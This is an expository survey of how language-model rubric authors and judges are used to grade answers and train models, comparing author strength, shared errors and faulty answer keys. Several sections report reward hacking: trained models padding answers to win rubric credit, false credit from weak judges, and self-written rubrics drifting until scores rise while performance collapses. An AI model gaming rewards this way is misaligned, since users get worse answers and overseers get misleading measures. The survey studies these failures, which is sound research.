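The researchers suggest that rubrics did not help with the research plans because a more capable judge such as Haiku 4.5 gains less from explicit guidance. They tested only two tasks, with one or two runs per method, so the 35% figure may not hold elsewhere.

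### Does a stronger author write a better rubric?

Gunjal and colleagues compared six models as rubric authors by having each write rubrics for medical questions without seeing reference answers. They used each set of rubrics to train a copy of Qwen2.5-7B, then tested it on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. They also tested rubrics that o3-mini wrote with access to reference answers.

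| Rubric author | Had reference answers | Trained model's score |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | yes | 35.9% |
| GPT-4o | no | 34.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | no | 32.7% |
| Qwen-72B | no | 32.7% |
| o3-mini | no | 32.4% |
| Qwen-7B | no | 31.9% |
| Qwen-32B | no | 31.1% |

These models are old, but the results are still informative. Having a rubric written for the question mattered far more than which model wrote it. Without reference answers, the best and worst authors were only 3.1 points apart, and the smallest author did slightly better than one more than four times its size. Giving o3-mini the reference answers added 3.5 points, more than any change of author did. In a related comparison, the score was 23.9% with the judge's own 1-to-10 ratings and no rubric, and 34.8% with physicians' rubrics.

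Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in *PaperGym*. They turned scientific papers into training tasks, taking each question from a paper's goal and background and the grading criteria mainly from its methods and experiments. They compared rubrics written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash with rubrics written by the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Both rubric authors were stronger than the evaluated model, Qwen3-1.7B.

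| Rubric author | Score for proposed methods | Score for experimental design |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 10.8 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.2 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14.2 | 10.5 |

The weaker author's rubrics produced about 40% of the improvement. Using Qwen3-8B to extract information from the papers instead reduced the improvement by about half as much, so writing the criteria was the harder job. This experiment trained the model by self-distillation, in which a copy of the model that can see the rubric guides a copy that cannot. No judge took part in the training, so the difference came from the rubrics. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash also graded the final answers, and it may have favoured plans that fit its own standards.

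*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics without training a model on them. GPT-5.6-Terra answered 105 HealthBench questions, then edited each answer just enough to meet every criterion in a model-written rubric. If that rubric captured what physicians wanted, the edited answer should also have met more of the physicians' criteria than the original.

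Edits made with Claude Opus 5's rubrics gained a net 11% of the physicians' criteria that the original answers had failed. With rubrics by DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Qwen3.8-27B, the gain was indistinguishable from zero. Standard comparisons, such as whether two rubrics rank answers similarly, showed few significant differences between the three authors.

All three authors did much better at detecting bad answers. When GPT-5.6-Terra edited its answers to fail a model-written rubric, the edited answers also failed 55–70% of the physicians' criteria that the originals had met. The model-written rubrics therefore covered much of what the answers already did right, but little of what they lacked. Opus 5's advantage was small, perhaps because GPT-5.6-Terra is not clearly weaker than any of the three authors. They may overlook the same things that its answers leave out.

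Author strength mattered more in PaperGym than in Rubrics as Rewards, perhaps because PaperGym's criteria required more specialist judgment. Most language models can state much of what makes a good medical answer, such as telling the patient when to seek urgent care. Identifying the ten points on which a research plan depends takes more scientific understanding, even with the paper at hand. The reference answers in the medical experiment also reduced the need for a strong author, because they gave o3-mini knowledge it would otherwise have had to supply itself.

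General ability is also an imperfect guide to skill at writing rubrics. *GenRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely rankings under model-written rubrics matched rankings under expert-written ones, using the same judge throughout. GPT-5.2's rubrics reached a correlation of 0.43, while those of ordinary Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters reached 0.15–0.21. After special training in rubric writing that started from about 207,000 example rubrics, a 4-billion-parameter model also reached 0.43.

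Even a strong author may not know what standard to apply. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), models graded reports on scenarios with planted weaknesses. Changing what the rubric's checks required moved the share of correct reports that passed from about 4% to about 96%, while changing the judge usually moved it by only a few points. Claude Opus revised one of its own rubrics after learning from 36 labelled reports that advice on fixing the weaknesses was optional. It had lacked this information about the task, and a more capable author might have lacked it too.

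### Over-optimisation

If a medical rubric rewards an answer for mentioning warning signs, a model in training can learn to list dozens of them, relevant or not, which raises its score but makes its answers worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking. It is a particular problem for rubrics because the author writes the criteria before seeing the answers that training will produce.

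In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the judge's contribution to reward hacking from the rubric's. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models then checked the verdicts, and the researchers counted credit given by the judge as false if all three rejected it.

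On medical questions, false credits rose from 39% to 65% of newly credited criteria during training with the weak judge, but stayed at 15–21% with the stronger judge. In about a third of false credits, the answer supplied only one of two things the criterion required. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

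The stronger judge did not fix the part of the problem caused by the rubric. When the three frontier models compared medical answers using the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions, but without it they preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. Human experts did not make this comparison, so the frontier models' preference for concise answers may have influenced the result.

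The researchers suggest that this happens because rubric authors write the criteria that are easy to write down. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something in the answer, and less than 9% was for checking that the content was true or that the answer avoided something. An author can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it might mislead or ramble.

### Telling excellent answers from good ones

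Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show mathematically why mistakes about the best answers do the most damage. In their analysis, an answer's true quality is the share of the untrained model's answers that it beats, so it runs from 0 to 1. Training multiplies the probability of an answer with score $s$ by an amount proportional to $w(s) = e^{s/\beta}$, where a smaller $\beta$ means harder training. If $q(s)$ is the true quality of an answer with score $s$, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average quality after training is the weighted average

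$$\frac{\int_0^1 w(s)\,q(s)\,ds}{\int_0^1 w(s)\,ds}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, training favours an answer that scores 1 over one that scores 0.5 by a factor of about 150, so the result depends almost entirely on whether the highest-scoring answers are really the best.

| How the rubric ranks the answers | Average quality after training |
|---|---|
| Correctly | 0.90 |
| Worst half in reverse order, the rest correctly | 0.90 |
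| Best half in reverse order, the rest correctly | 0.60 |

Average quality before training is 0.50, so a rubric that reverses the best half wastes most of the possible improvement.

Rubrics written from the question alone are weakest at comparing strong answers. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, applied them. GPT-4.1-mini picked the better of two weaker answers 66% of the time but the better of two stronger ones only 40% of the time, with ties counted as errors. The researchers then showed GPT-4.1 pairs of answers and had it add criteria that distinguished them. For example, two answers about a patient with serious symptoms had the same score until GPT-4.1 added a requirement to recommend urgent imaging.

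The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on each version of the rubrics and compared its medical answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a more fully trained model of the same size.

| What GPT-4.1 saw when writing the rubric | Correct choices between two strong answers | Win rate on medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 40.3% | 21.7% |
| One pair of good answers | 42.2% | 22.4% |
| One pair of excellent answers | 45.8% | 26.5% |
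| Four pairs of excellent answers | 49.2% | 31.4% |
| Four pairs of excellent answers from varied models | 47.9% | 34.4% |

The same author wrote the rubrics throughout, so the improvement came from the answers it had compared. GPT-4.1 also decided which answers won, but the trained model's HealthBench score rose too, from 0.300 with the first rubrics to 0.351 with the last. Longer runs still led to over-optimisation, but it began much later with the refined rubrics.

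A strong author needs to see answers at least as good as those the model will eventually write. Ye and Benton restarted training from the original model, using the fine-tuned judges from different rounds. The first-round judge, which had seen only the untrained model's stories, did not recover the full gap, but the judges from the next two rounds, which had also learned from stories written during training, did. The author therefore has to come back during training to keep a judge or rubric useful, which uses up some of the time the rubric was meant to save.

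### When no stronger author is available

Ye and Benton designed their method for cases where experts can still judge answers well but there are too many for them to judge. AI developers are in this position when they train their smaller models, because their best model can write the rubrics. For the best model itself, a stronger author would have to be a human expert or a combination of weaker authors.

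The rubric author's lead over the evaluated model can also shrink during training. In the full PaperGym training, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the rubrics and a copy of Qwen3-8B judged Qwen3-8B's answers. Qwen3-8B's score on ResearchQA, a test of research questions from many fields, rose from 66.7 to 73.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 79.6, so training closed about half of the gap between them.

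## When the author and the evaluated model are about equal

The rubric author may be the evaluated model in a second role, or another model of similar ability. Either way, it will rarely know an answer that the evaluated model could not have found. Its rubric can still improve the grading, because checking a requirement may be easier than solving the problem, and the author may have information that the model lacked when it answered.

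### Checks an equal author can write

Suppose a question asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633. An author that cannot find them can still write the criterion "the two numbers multiply to 8,633", and any judge with a calculator can apply it to the answer "89 and 97". The formula that ties a judge's discrimination to its problem-solving skill does not hold here, because neither the author nor the judge needs to solve the problem. *Competence, Not Accuracy* makes the same exception for easy checks of an answer's units, how a formula behaves in an extreme case, or one step of a proof.

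Many questions have few such checks. If the question is which drug a patient should take, the author has to work out the answer before it can write the most important criterion, and an author that is only equally capable will get it wrong about as often as the model does.

Setting the criteria before reading the answer can help even when the author and the evaluated model are about equally capable. A judge that reads a fluent answer first may accept its reasoning and adjust the criteria to fit. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues barred the human rubric writers in RubricBench from using any criterion that depended on a particular answer.

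*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) tested a strict version of this idea on four small programming tasks. In each run, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 solutions over 12 rounds, starting each later round from the two best-scoring solutions so far. Half of the score came from visible tests and half from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden tests then showed which solutions really worked.

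One task was to merge number ranges that overlap or touch. Many of Sonnet's solutions also merged ranges that do not touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. With ordinary judging, 90 of the 96 solutions in one run and 93 in another scored well despite failing the hidden tests. Opus found the faulty line and gave it as a reason for a perfect score. When Gozel had Opus write its own solution first and compare Sonnet's solutions with it, no wrong solution scored well in either run.

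On a task about reading durations, the same procedure made the grading worse. The number of wrong solutions that scored well rose from 37 to 50 and from 41 to 75, because Opus's own solution wrongly accepted badly formed input. Committing to a solution in advance kept Opus from adopting Sonnet's mistakes, but it also led Opus to treat its own mistakes as correct when grading.

Opus is the more expensive model, but it had no reliable advantage on these tasks. In separate trials it solved the range task in only one of three attempts, so it was partly lucky to have committed to a correct solution. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved that task in all three attempts, and as an ordinary judge it gave high scores to only 4 wrong solutions out of 96.

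### Errors the author shares with the evaluated model

In the physics question about the ball, an author about as capable as the model might make the same arithmetic slip and write 40 in the key. The earlier formula for a judge's discrimination, $\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + c - \rho)$, shows how much such shared errors matter. If the judge applies the key perfectly, $c$ is now the chance that the key is right when the model's answer is right, and $\rho$ is the chance that the key repeats the model's mistake when the answer is wrong.

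With $c = 0.7$, the AUC is 0.80 if $\rho = 0.1$, 0.60 if $\rho = 0.5$, and 0.50, no better than guessing, if $\rho = 0.7$. In the extreme case, a model that always gives the same answer to a question would approve all its own answers, right or wrong, so its key would have an AUC of 0.5 however often the model was right.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake. It compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

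$\rho$ is the 60% figure multiplied by the chance that the author is wrong on a question the model has missed. If the author is wrong on a third of those questions, $\rho$ is 0.2 and the AUC is 0.75. If the questions the model misses are hard for the author too, and the author is wrong on five sixths of them, $\rho$ is 0.5 and the AUC is 0.60.

Kim and colleagues also graded models using another model's answers as the key. This overrated models less accurate than the model that wrote the key, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct. It underrated more accurate models, because right answers that the key's author had missed counted as wrong. Models from the same company as the key's author often benefited most.

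Shared errors also affect judges that have no answer key. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of how much more two models agree than their accuracies would produce by chance, counting different wrong answers as disagreement. Nine judges marked answers right or wrong from their own knowledge, and every judge gave higher scores to models similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which was more accurate.

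Both studies found that errors become more alike as models improve. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and the more accurate groups shared more mistakes. If that trend has continued, an equally capable rubric author is most likely to share the evaluated model's mistakes when that model is among the best. The models in both studies are old, but newer ones still share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

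A rubric author that is a different kind of model from the evaluated one can reduce the problem. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. They estimated how differently two models write by measuring how much space a file-compression program saved when it compressed their answers to unrelated prompts together rather than separately. After subtracting the overlap expected by chance, the pairs that wrote most differently shared about half as many wrong answers as the pairs that wrote most alike. This correlation is fairly weak after allowing for ability and similarity of meaning, and even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would produce.

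These figures are mostly about answering questions, and the evidence on applying criteria is mixed. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that their errors were correlated, even with each vendor's more capable version. But *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that three frontier models shared only 16% of their errors when checking research reports and 21% when checking programming work. Some judges were strict and others lenient, so they failed on different criteria.

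When a rubric has no answer key, a blind spot shared by the author and the model may appear as a missing criterion. If neither thinks of a drug interaction, for example, the answer will not mention it and the rubric will have no criterion for it.

### Learning to write rubrics from verified outcomes

*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li et al., 2026) gives a single 4-billion-parameter model all three roles. The model splits a large task into subtasks and hands each one to a copy of itself. Before the copy starts, the model writes a weighted rubric for the subtask, and the rubric cannot be changed afterwards. Another copy then scores the finished work, and that score is the reward for training the model to solve subtasks. The environment checks only whether the whole task succeeded.

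The researchers tried different rubric authors and judges in a crafting game where the model has to make an item from simpler ones. They compared the model with Kimi, a much stronger model. "Rubric training" in the table means extra training in writing rubrics.

| Rubric author | Judge | Rubric training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | The model itself | none | 72.26% |
| Kimi | The model itself | none | 71.41% |
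| Kimi | Kimi | none | 73.10% |
| The model itself, with one rubric for all subtasks | The model itself | none | 67.77% |
| The model itself | The model itself | ranking against verified outcomes | 74.84% |
| The model itself | The model itself | ranking, plus a reward for spread-out scores | 65.77% |

Without rubric training, the model did about as well with its own rubrics as with Kimi's. Perhaps crafting subtasks are so simple that a small model can already specify what counts as success. Writing a separate rubric for each subtask mattered more than which model wrote it.

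Rubric training put the model ahead of all four untrained arrangements. To train the rubric writer, the researchers restarted the game from the point of delegation and had the model attempt the same subtask several times. A program determined which attempts had succeeded. The model then learned to write rubrics that gave successes higher scores than failures, using a ranking loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P} \max(0,\ \delta - s_i + s_j)$$

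Here $P$ is the set of pairs in which attempt $i$ succeeded and attempt $j$ failed, $s_i$ and $s_j$ are their rubric scores, and $\delta$ is the minimum lead a success should have over a failure. With $\delta = 0.2$, the loss is zero if the success scores 0.9 and the failure 0.5. If they score 0.7 and 0.6, the lead is 0.1 too small, so the loss is 0.1. If the rubric ranks them the wrong way round, at 0.5 and 0.7, the loss is 0.4. The researchers skip groups in which all attempts succeed or all fail, because there is nothing to rank.

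Lyu and colleagues rejected the simpler method of rewarding the rubric writer whenever the whole task succeeds, because the parent model that writes the rubrics has the same weights as the copies that solve the subtasks. They argue that the two roles could adapt to each other, so that rubric scores rise while the work does not improve. For instance, the parent could drift towards criteria that its copies find easy to meet.

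That is an argument rather than an experimental result, but the last row of the table shows a related failure. The researchers added a reward for rubrics with widely spread scores, which requires no verified outcomes, and the share of tasks solved fell by 9 points. Spread alone does not show that a rubric is right, because scores of 0.9 and 0.1 are just as far apart when the worse attempt gets the 0.9.

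The lead over Kimi in both roles is only 1.7 points, and results varied by more than a point between the three runs of each version. The evidence is clearer in a second game, where copies have to coordinate. There the model solved 51.1% of tasks with its untrained rubrics, slightly less than the 51.9% it reached when an outside judge marked each subtask pass or fail. It solved 60.3% with rubric training. Self-written rubrics alone added nothing, so the improvement came from matching the rubrics to verified outcomes.

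In the second game no program could check the subtasks, so an external language model decided which attempts had succeeded. The method reduced this outside supervision but still needed about 44,000 calls to the external model, compared with 148,000 when the model judged every subtask directly. Lyu and colleagues tested only one small model in two artificial games.

### Criteria that every answer meets

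A criterion helps training only while some answers meet it and others do not. Once every answer meets it, the criterion is saturated and adds the same amount to every score. Saturation can happen quickly when the rubric author and the evaluated model are the same model, because the author tends to write criteria that the model already meets.

In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) dealt with saturation by rewarding the rubric author for criteria that are still informative. Their model solves mathematics problems and also writes rubrics for the reasoning it produces before its final answer. A typical criterion is to avoid tangents after a certain step. A separate model decides whether each piece of reasoning meets the criteria.

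A criterion counts only if, in a batch of attempts at the same problem, some attempts meet it and others don't, and meeting it has a correlation above 0.2 with reaching the right answer. Suppose four of eight attempts are right. If three of the right attempts and one of the wrong ones meet the criterion, the correlation is 0.5 and the criterion counts. If all eight meet it, the researchers discard it. The rubric writer's reward is the share of its criteria that count, so the writer has to find new criteria once every attempt meets the old ones.

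Without this reward, the model's scores under its own rubrics rose during training, but the criteria's correlation with correct answers stayed flat. With the reward, that correlation rose and the model's scores fell, because the criteria became harder to meet. The full method raised average accuracy across seven tests by about 1.3 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.9 points for a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with rewarding correct answers alone.

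The author in this scheme reads one of the model's attempts before writing criteria, so it could fit a criterion to that attempt. Testing the criterion on the other attempts limits this risk. The model also improved when the researchers rewarded only its reasoning and not its final answers. But the method still used known answers to decide which criteria counted, so it too depends on outcomes that somebody can verify.

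### Rubrics based on search

For open-ended questions without verified outcomes, the rubric author can look for evidence instead. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the author searches for the facts, constraints and common mistakes relevant to each question, then turns them into criteria. The evaluated model can search too, but the author uses all of its searches to find out what a good answer needs.

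They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions with rubrics written by GPT-5, Gemini or the model itself. In the last case, the trained model wrote new rubrics for the next round. The first column below shows the average score on three tests of agentic tasks, in which a model works through several steps with tools such as search. The second shows the average score on three multiple-choice tests of expert knowledge and reasoning.

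| Rubric author | Agentic tasks | Expert questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 48.4 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5 | 51.3 | 69.7 |
| Gemini | 51.1 | 72.0 |
| The model itself, round 1 | 48.7 | 72.8 |
| The model itself, round 2 | 49.0 | 71.4 |
| The model itself, round 3 | 49.4 | 73.0 |

On expert questions, the model's own rubrics did at least as well as those of the two stronger authors in rounds one and three. These tests have fixed answers, so the improvement cannot come from grading the model by its own standards. On agentic tasks, however, the first round lost nearly all of the benefit that GPT-5's rubrics brought. By round three the model had regained only 0.7 of the 2.6 points, although Mei and colleagues describe the later rounds as repairing the loss. Differences of a point or two may be noise, since each test used at most 400 questions.

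One possible reason is that GPT-5's rubrics covered more aspects of each question, 6.5 on average against 4.7 for the model's first-round rubrics. Almost all of GPT-5's rubrics also included numerical thresholds, compared with only 4% of the model's. Breadth seems to help when an answer has to cover many points. In a separate comparison, larger rubrics generally worked better for agentic tasks and small ones for expert questions.

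Searching did not prevent serious mistakes. For a question about preventing strokes in a patient with an irregular heartbeat, the first-round rubric required the answer to recommend overlapping treatment with warfarin and a newer blood thinner, which conflicts with standard practice. A model that followed the guidelines would have lost credit. The second-round rubric no longer contained the error, even without outside correction, but the method does not ensure that such errors are removed.

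### When rubric and model drift together

Mei and colleagues also continued the process past their usual stopping point, using a 30-billion-parameter model. An extreme score in this table is at or very near 0 or 1.

| Round | Average score under its own rubrics | Extreme scores | Result on agentic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 10% | 50.8 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 5% | 51.3 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 20% | 51.1 |
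| 4 | 0.66 | 25% | 22.7 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 77% | training failed |

In round four, the model gave itself its highest scores yet while its performance on agentic tasks fell by more than half. Its answers were grammatical but off topic. Each round had trained the next rubric author on a slightly distorted standard, and the distortions accumulated. Lyu and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of drift by tying their rubrics to verified outcomes.

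The share of extreme scores was a warning sign one round before the collapse. Mei and colleagues recommend stopping training when this share exceeds both 15% and twice the previous round's share. Here, that rule would have stopped training after round three. It doesn't require known answers, but they tested it on only two models. The second, with 14 billion parameters, also got worse after round two, although its scores under its own rubrics were falling rather than rising.

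## When the author is weaker than the evaluated model

When the author and the model are equally capable, the main danger is a mistake they share. A weaker author also makes mistakes that the model does not, and a judge following the rubric then marks right answers as wrong.

### A key that is wrong more often than the model

Suppose an exam has 3,000 questions with four possible answers each. The author's key is right on 80% of the questions and the model on 95%. Their mistakes are independent, and when either is wrong, each of the three wrong answers is equally likely. A judge compares the model's answers with the key and makes no errors.

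| | Key right | Key wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 2,280 passed | 570 failed |
| Model wrong | 120 failed | 10 passed, 20 failed |

The judge passes 2,290 of the 3,000 answers, so a model that is right 95% of the time scores 76%. Of the 710 answers that fail, 570 (80%) are right. A perfect model would score only 80%, while a model that copied the author's answers, including the wrong ones, would score 100%. Training on this score would reward a model for learning the author's mistakes.

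To see when a disagreement points to the author, let $q$ be the author's accuracy and $m$ the model's, and leave aside the questions that both get wrong. The author is at fault with probability $m(1-q)$ and the model with probability $q(1-m)$. The difference is

$$m(1-q) - q(1-m) = m - q$$

A disagreement is therefore more likely to be the author's error exactly when the model is more accurate than the author. Here the probability of a disagreement in which the author is wrong is 0.19, compared with 0.04 for one in which the model is wrong, so the author is nearly five times as likely to be the one in error.

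The scores are still informative. The key passes 80% of right answers and about 7% of wrong ones, which gives an AUC of 0.87. All but 10 of the 2,290 passes are correct. The key can also rank models correctly, since a model that is right 85% of the time would score 69%. But four out of five fail marks are on right answers, so they are not a reliable list of the model's mistakes.

An author's accuracy is hard to measure without a better key, but agreement between authors puts an upper limit on it. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) develops bounds of this kind for tasks where human labels are the only standard. As a simple illustration, suppose two people write keys independently, each is right with probability $q$, and they agree on 65% of the questions. Both are right with probability $q^2$, which cannot exceed 0.65, so each is right at most 81% of the time. The paper concludes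 that some sentiment classifiers had already become more accurate than the people who labelled the data.

### Right answers that failed

This problem now arises when frontier models are tested on hard physics questions. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations collected from specialists in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a leading expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model, reached the right final answer on 49 of them. The researchers had at first marked several of those 49 answers wrong, but when they consulted the specialists, they learned that the original solutions contained subtle errors. After the specialists corrected the solutions, Astra's answer was right in every case.

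These specialists were weaker than the model only in that they made more mistakes on these calculations, which is what matters for an answer key. They could still recognise a mistake when a disagreement led them to check. But if a specialist and Astra had made the same mistake, the answer would have passed and nobody would have had a reason to check it. Some specialists had used AI tools in their own solutions, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

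*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of six existing benchmarks by physicists. In the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by subject experts, the physicists examined 98 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. The question or its answer key was defective in 86 cases, the grader had rejected a right answer despite a correct key in 4, and the model was at fault in the other 8.

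That result is partly due to how the researchers chose the questions. A model that reliably finds the right answer will fail every time on a question with a wrong answer key, so the questions it always fails include unusually many wrong keys. The 86 defects also include ambiguous questions. In another benchmark, for example, a question about an energy didn't specify which of two conventions to use, and the two answers differ by a factor of four. The reviewers could also see the model's answers, which may have influenced some verdicts.

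The audit of a condensed matter benchmark avoids the selection problem because physicists reviewed all 50 questions, whether or not the model had answered them correctly. They repaired 29 and discarded one.

*Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) based its answer keys on prize-winning papers from mathematical modelling contests, and at least one key was wrong. One problem asks how fast the head of a dancing dragon, a long chain of performers, can go through a turn if no part of the dragon may exceed 2 metres per second. Twelve models found the right value but lost marks because the contest paper had it wrong. A check against the speed limit showed that the paper's answer was impossible.

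Scoring errors sometimes favour the model instead. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a test of AI agents in which faulty scoring passed many wrong results. Correcting the scoring cut the overall success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%. An audit of only the answers marked as failures would have missed these errors.

An answer key can be wrong for reasons other than its author's lack of ability. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a case in which software extracted 12 from a solution whose answer was 6, so the key counted the right answer as wrong. Careful proofreading would catch that mistake, whereas the errors in TheoPhysEval took a specialist to find.

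### Treating passes and failures differently

When a list of acceptable answers is incomplete, passes are reliable but failures are not, as in the worked example. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) estimate that about 30% of the answers marked wrong in EVOUNA, a public dataset of answers to factual questions, are right, while only about 4% of those marked right are wrong. In a smaller sample from other datasets, requiring an exact match with the reference list rejected 48 of 115 right answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. Some lists omitted correct answers or different wordings of them, and some reference answers were partly wrong.

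A capable judge does not solve this problem if it has only the reference list. The researchers found 26 correct answers among those that EVOUNA marks as wrong. Language-model judges with only the list gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, while judges that also had facts retrieved for the question gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

Feng and colleagues therefore built a grader that accepts an answer if it matches the list and otherwise searches Wikipedia for evidence. It searches using only the question, so the answer cannot influence what it finds. This grader withheld about 8% of the credit that right answers deserved, compared with 20% for a yes-or-no judge that had only the list. But it gave wrong answers 7% of full credit, compared with 3% for the yes-or-no judge, so it would be the worse choice where accepting a wrong answer is dangerous.

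Disagreements can also show which parts of a key need checking. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) flagged every multiple-choice statistics question that at most one of the tested models had answered correctly. A manual review found two wrong keys among 25 questions in a high-school exam and none in two other exams. The remaining flagged questions were hard, depended on images or referred to other questions. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that reviewers confirmed flaws in up to 84% of the questions flagged as most suspicious. Using disagreements this way requires someone who can judge whether a flagged question is actually flawed.

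### Criteria that survive a weaker author

A rubric can contain much more than an answer key, and some criteria are sound even if the author could not have produced the answer. Suppose a shop owner asks a model to plan a delivery van's route to 40 addresses, and the model is much better than the owner at planning routes.

| Criterion | Type | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| The pharmacy gets its delivery before noon | What the user wants | Yes |
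| The van never enters the pedestrian zone | Prohibition | Yes |
| The route includes all 40 addresses | Cheaply checked property | Yes |
| The route is no longer than last week's | Minimum standard | Yes, though it may be too easy |
| The route matches the owner's plan | Answer key | No, it fails better routes |
| The van always goes to the nearest remaining address | Prescribed method | No, it excludes better methods |
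| The van serves the north side first, then the centre | Fixed solution steps | No, unless the owner needs that order |

The owner can set a deadline for the pharmacy without knowing how to meet it. But the key, the method and the fixed steps all come from the owner's attempt to plan the route, so they are only as good as that attempt.

Of the criteria in the dragon problem, the limit of 2 metres per second was sound, but the value the researchers had calculated from it was wrong. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) found a similar conflict in a set of tax questions. The instructions said that one amount could not fall below zero, but the program that generated the answer keys left this rule out. Restoring it changed 27 of the 300 keys.

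A rubric that prescribes fixed solution steps will be wrong if its author misunderstands the method. *Fantastic Bugs* found many answer keys that treated a constant percentage change as a constant amount. For example, if a machine worth £100 loses 10% of its value each year, it is worth £81 after two years. A rubric that subtracts £10 twice gives £80 and fails every model that calculates correctly.

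Turning an exact target into a minimum standard can keep some answer keys usable. Where a larger or smaller number is clearly better, Wu and colleagues give full marks to any answer that equals or beats the prize-winning paper. Whoever writes such a criterion has to know which direction is better, but not the best possible result. Answers must still be checked separately against the problem's constraints, because an impossible answer can easily look like an improvement.

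The sorting has exceptions. A physics teacher may want students to practise a particular method, so using that method is part of success. An answer key can also be reliable if its author started from the answer. One TheoPhysEval problem showed a curve generated from an equation and asked for the equation. Its author knew the answer from the start, but none of the five AI agents tested found it. Chandra and colleagues add that the solution depended on a loose reading of the question, so even this kind of key can be unfair.

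Even if each criterion holds up on its own, the set may still leave something out. The owner might forget to require the driver to obey speed limits, and the planner could then propose a route that meets every deadline only if the driver speeds. A stronger planner is better at finding such gaps.

### Weights in the wrong order

Even when every criterion is sound, an author can misjudge which ones matter most. In the rubric for the physics question about the ball, the correct final figure had a weight of 5 and the right unit a weight of 1. If the author had swapped these weights, the wrong answer of "40 metres" would have scored 0.8 instead of 0.4. With the correct figure, the answer would have scored 0.9 under either weighting.

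*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) looked for this problem in 60 rubrics written by human experts for professional work and command-line computing tasks. A panel of five experts voted on whether each criterion was essential, and the researchers compared the votes with the rubric's weights. In 10 of the 48 rubrics where they could make this comparison, the correlation was negative, meaning that less essential criteria tended to have more weight. The correlation was weakly positive on average, at about 0.2.

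The "experts" on the panel were GPT-5.5 playing five roles that it had devised for each task. The result therefore shows that human authors and GPT-5.5 often disagree about how important a criterion is, but not which was right. Each criterion had only five votes, so one or two votes could change its rank. The human authors may also have known what a client would care about, while the model had to infer it from the task description.

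A related result depends less on the exact ranking. The researchers calculated the score for an answer that met every criterion except the essential one with the least weight. On average, such an answer kept 95% of the full score. The panel still decided which criteria were essential, but long rubrics that add up many small weights will tend to give high scores to answers with this kind of failure, whoever judges them. If a single failure would make an answer useless, the author needs a rule that caps the score when it occurs. Writing that rule requires knowing what the answer is for, but not how to produce it.

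### Knowing what counts as success

Some criteria are correct because the author has the authority to set them. If a shop owner prefers a longer delivery route that reaches regular customers first, a model's greater skill at planning routes doesn't make that preference wrong. The owner may also know things that the model does not, such as which customer complained last week. People can therefore be better at specifying success than a model that outperforms them at the task, as the human rubric writers in RubricBench were when they required an answer to ask for a missing interest rate.

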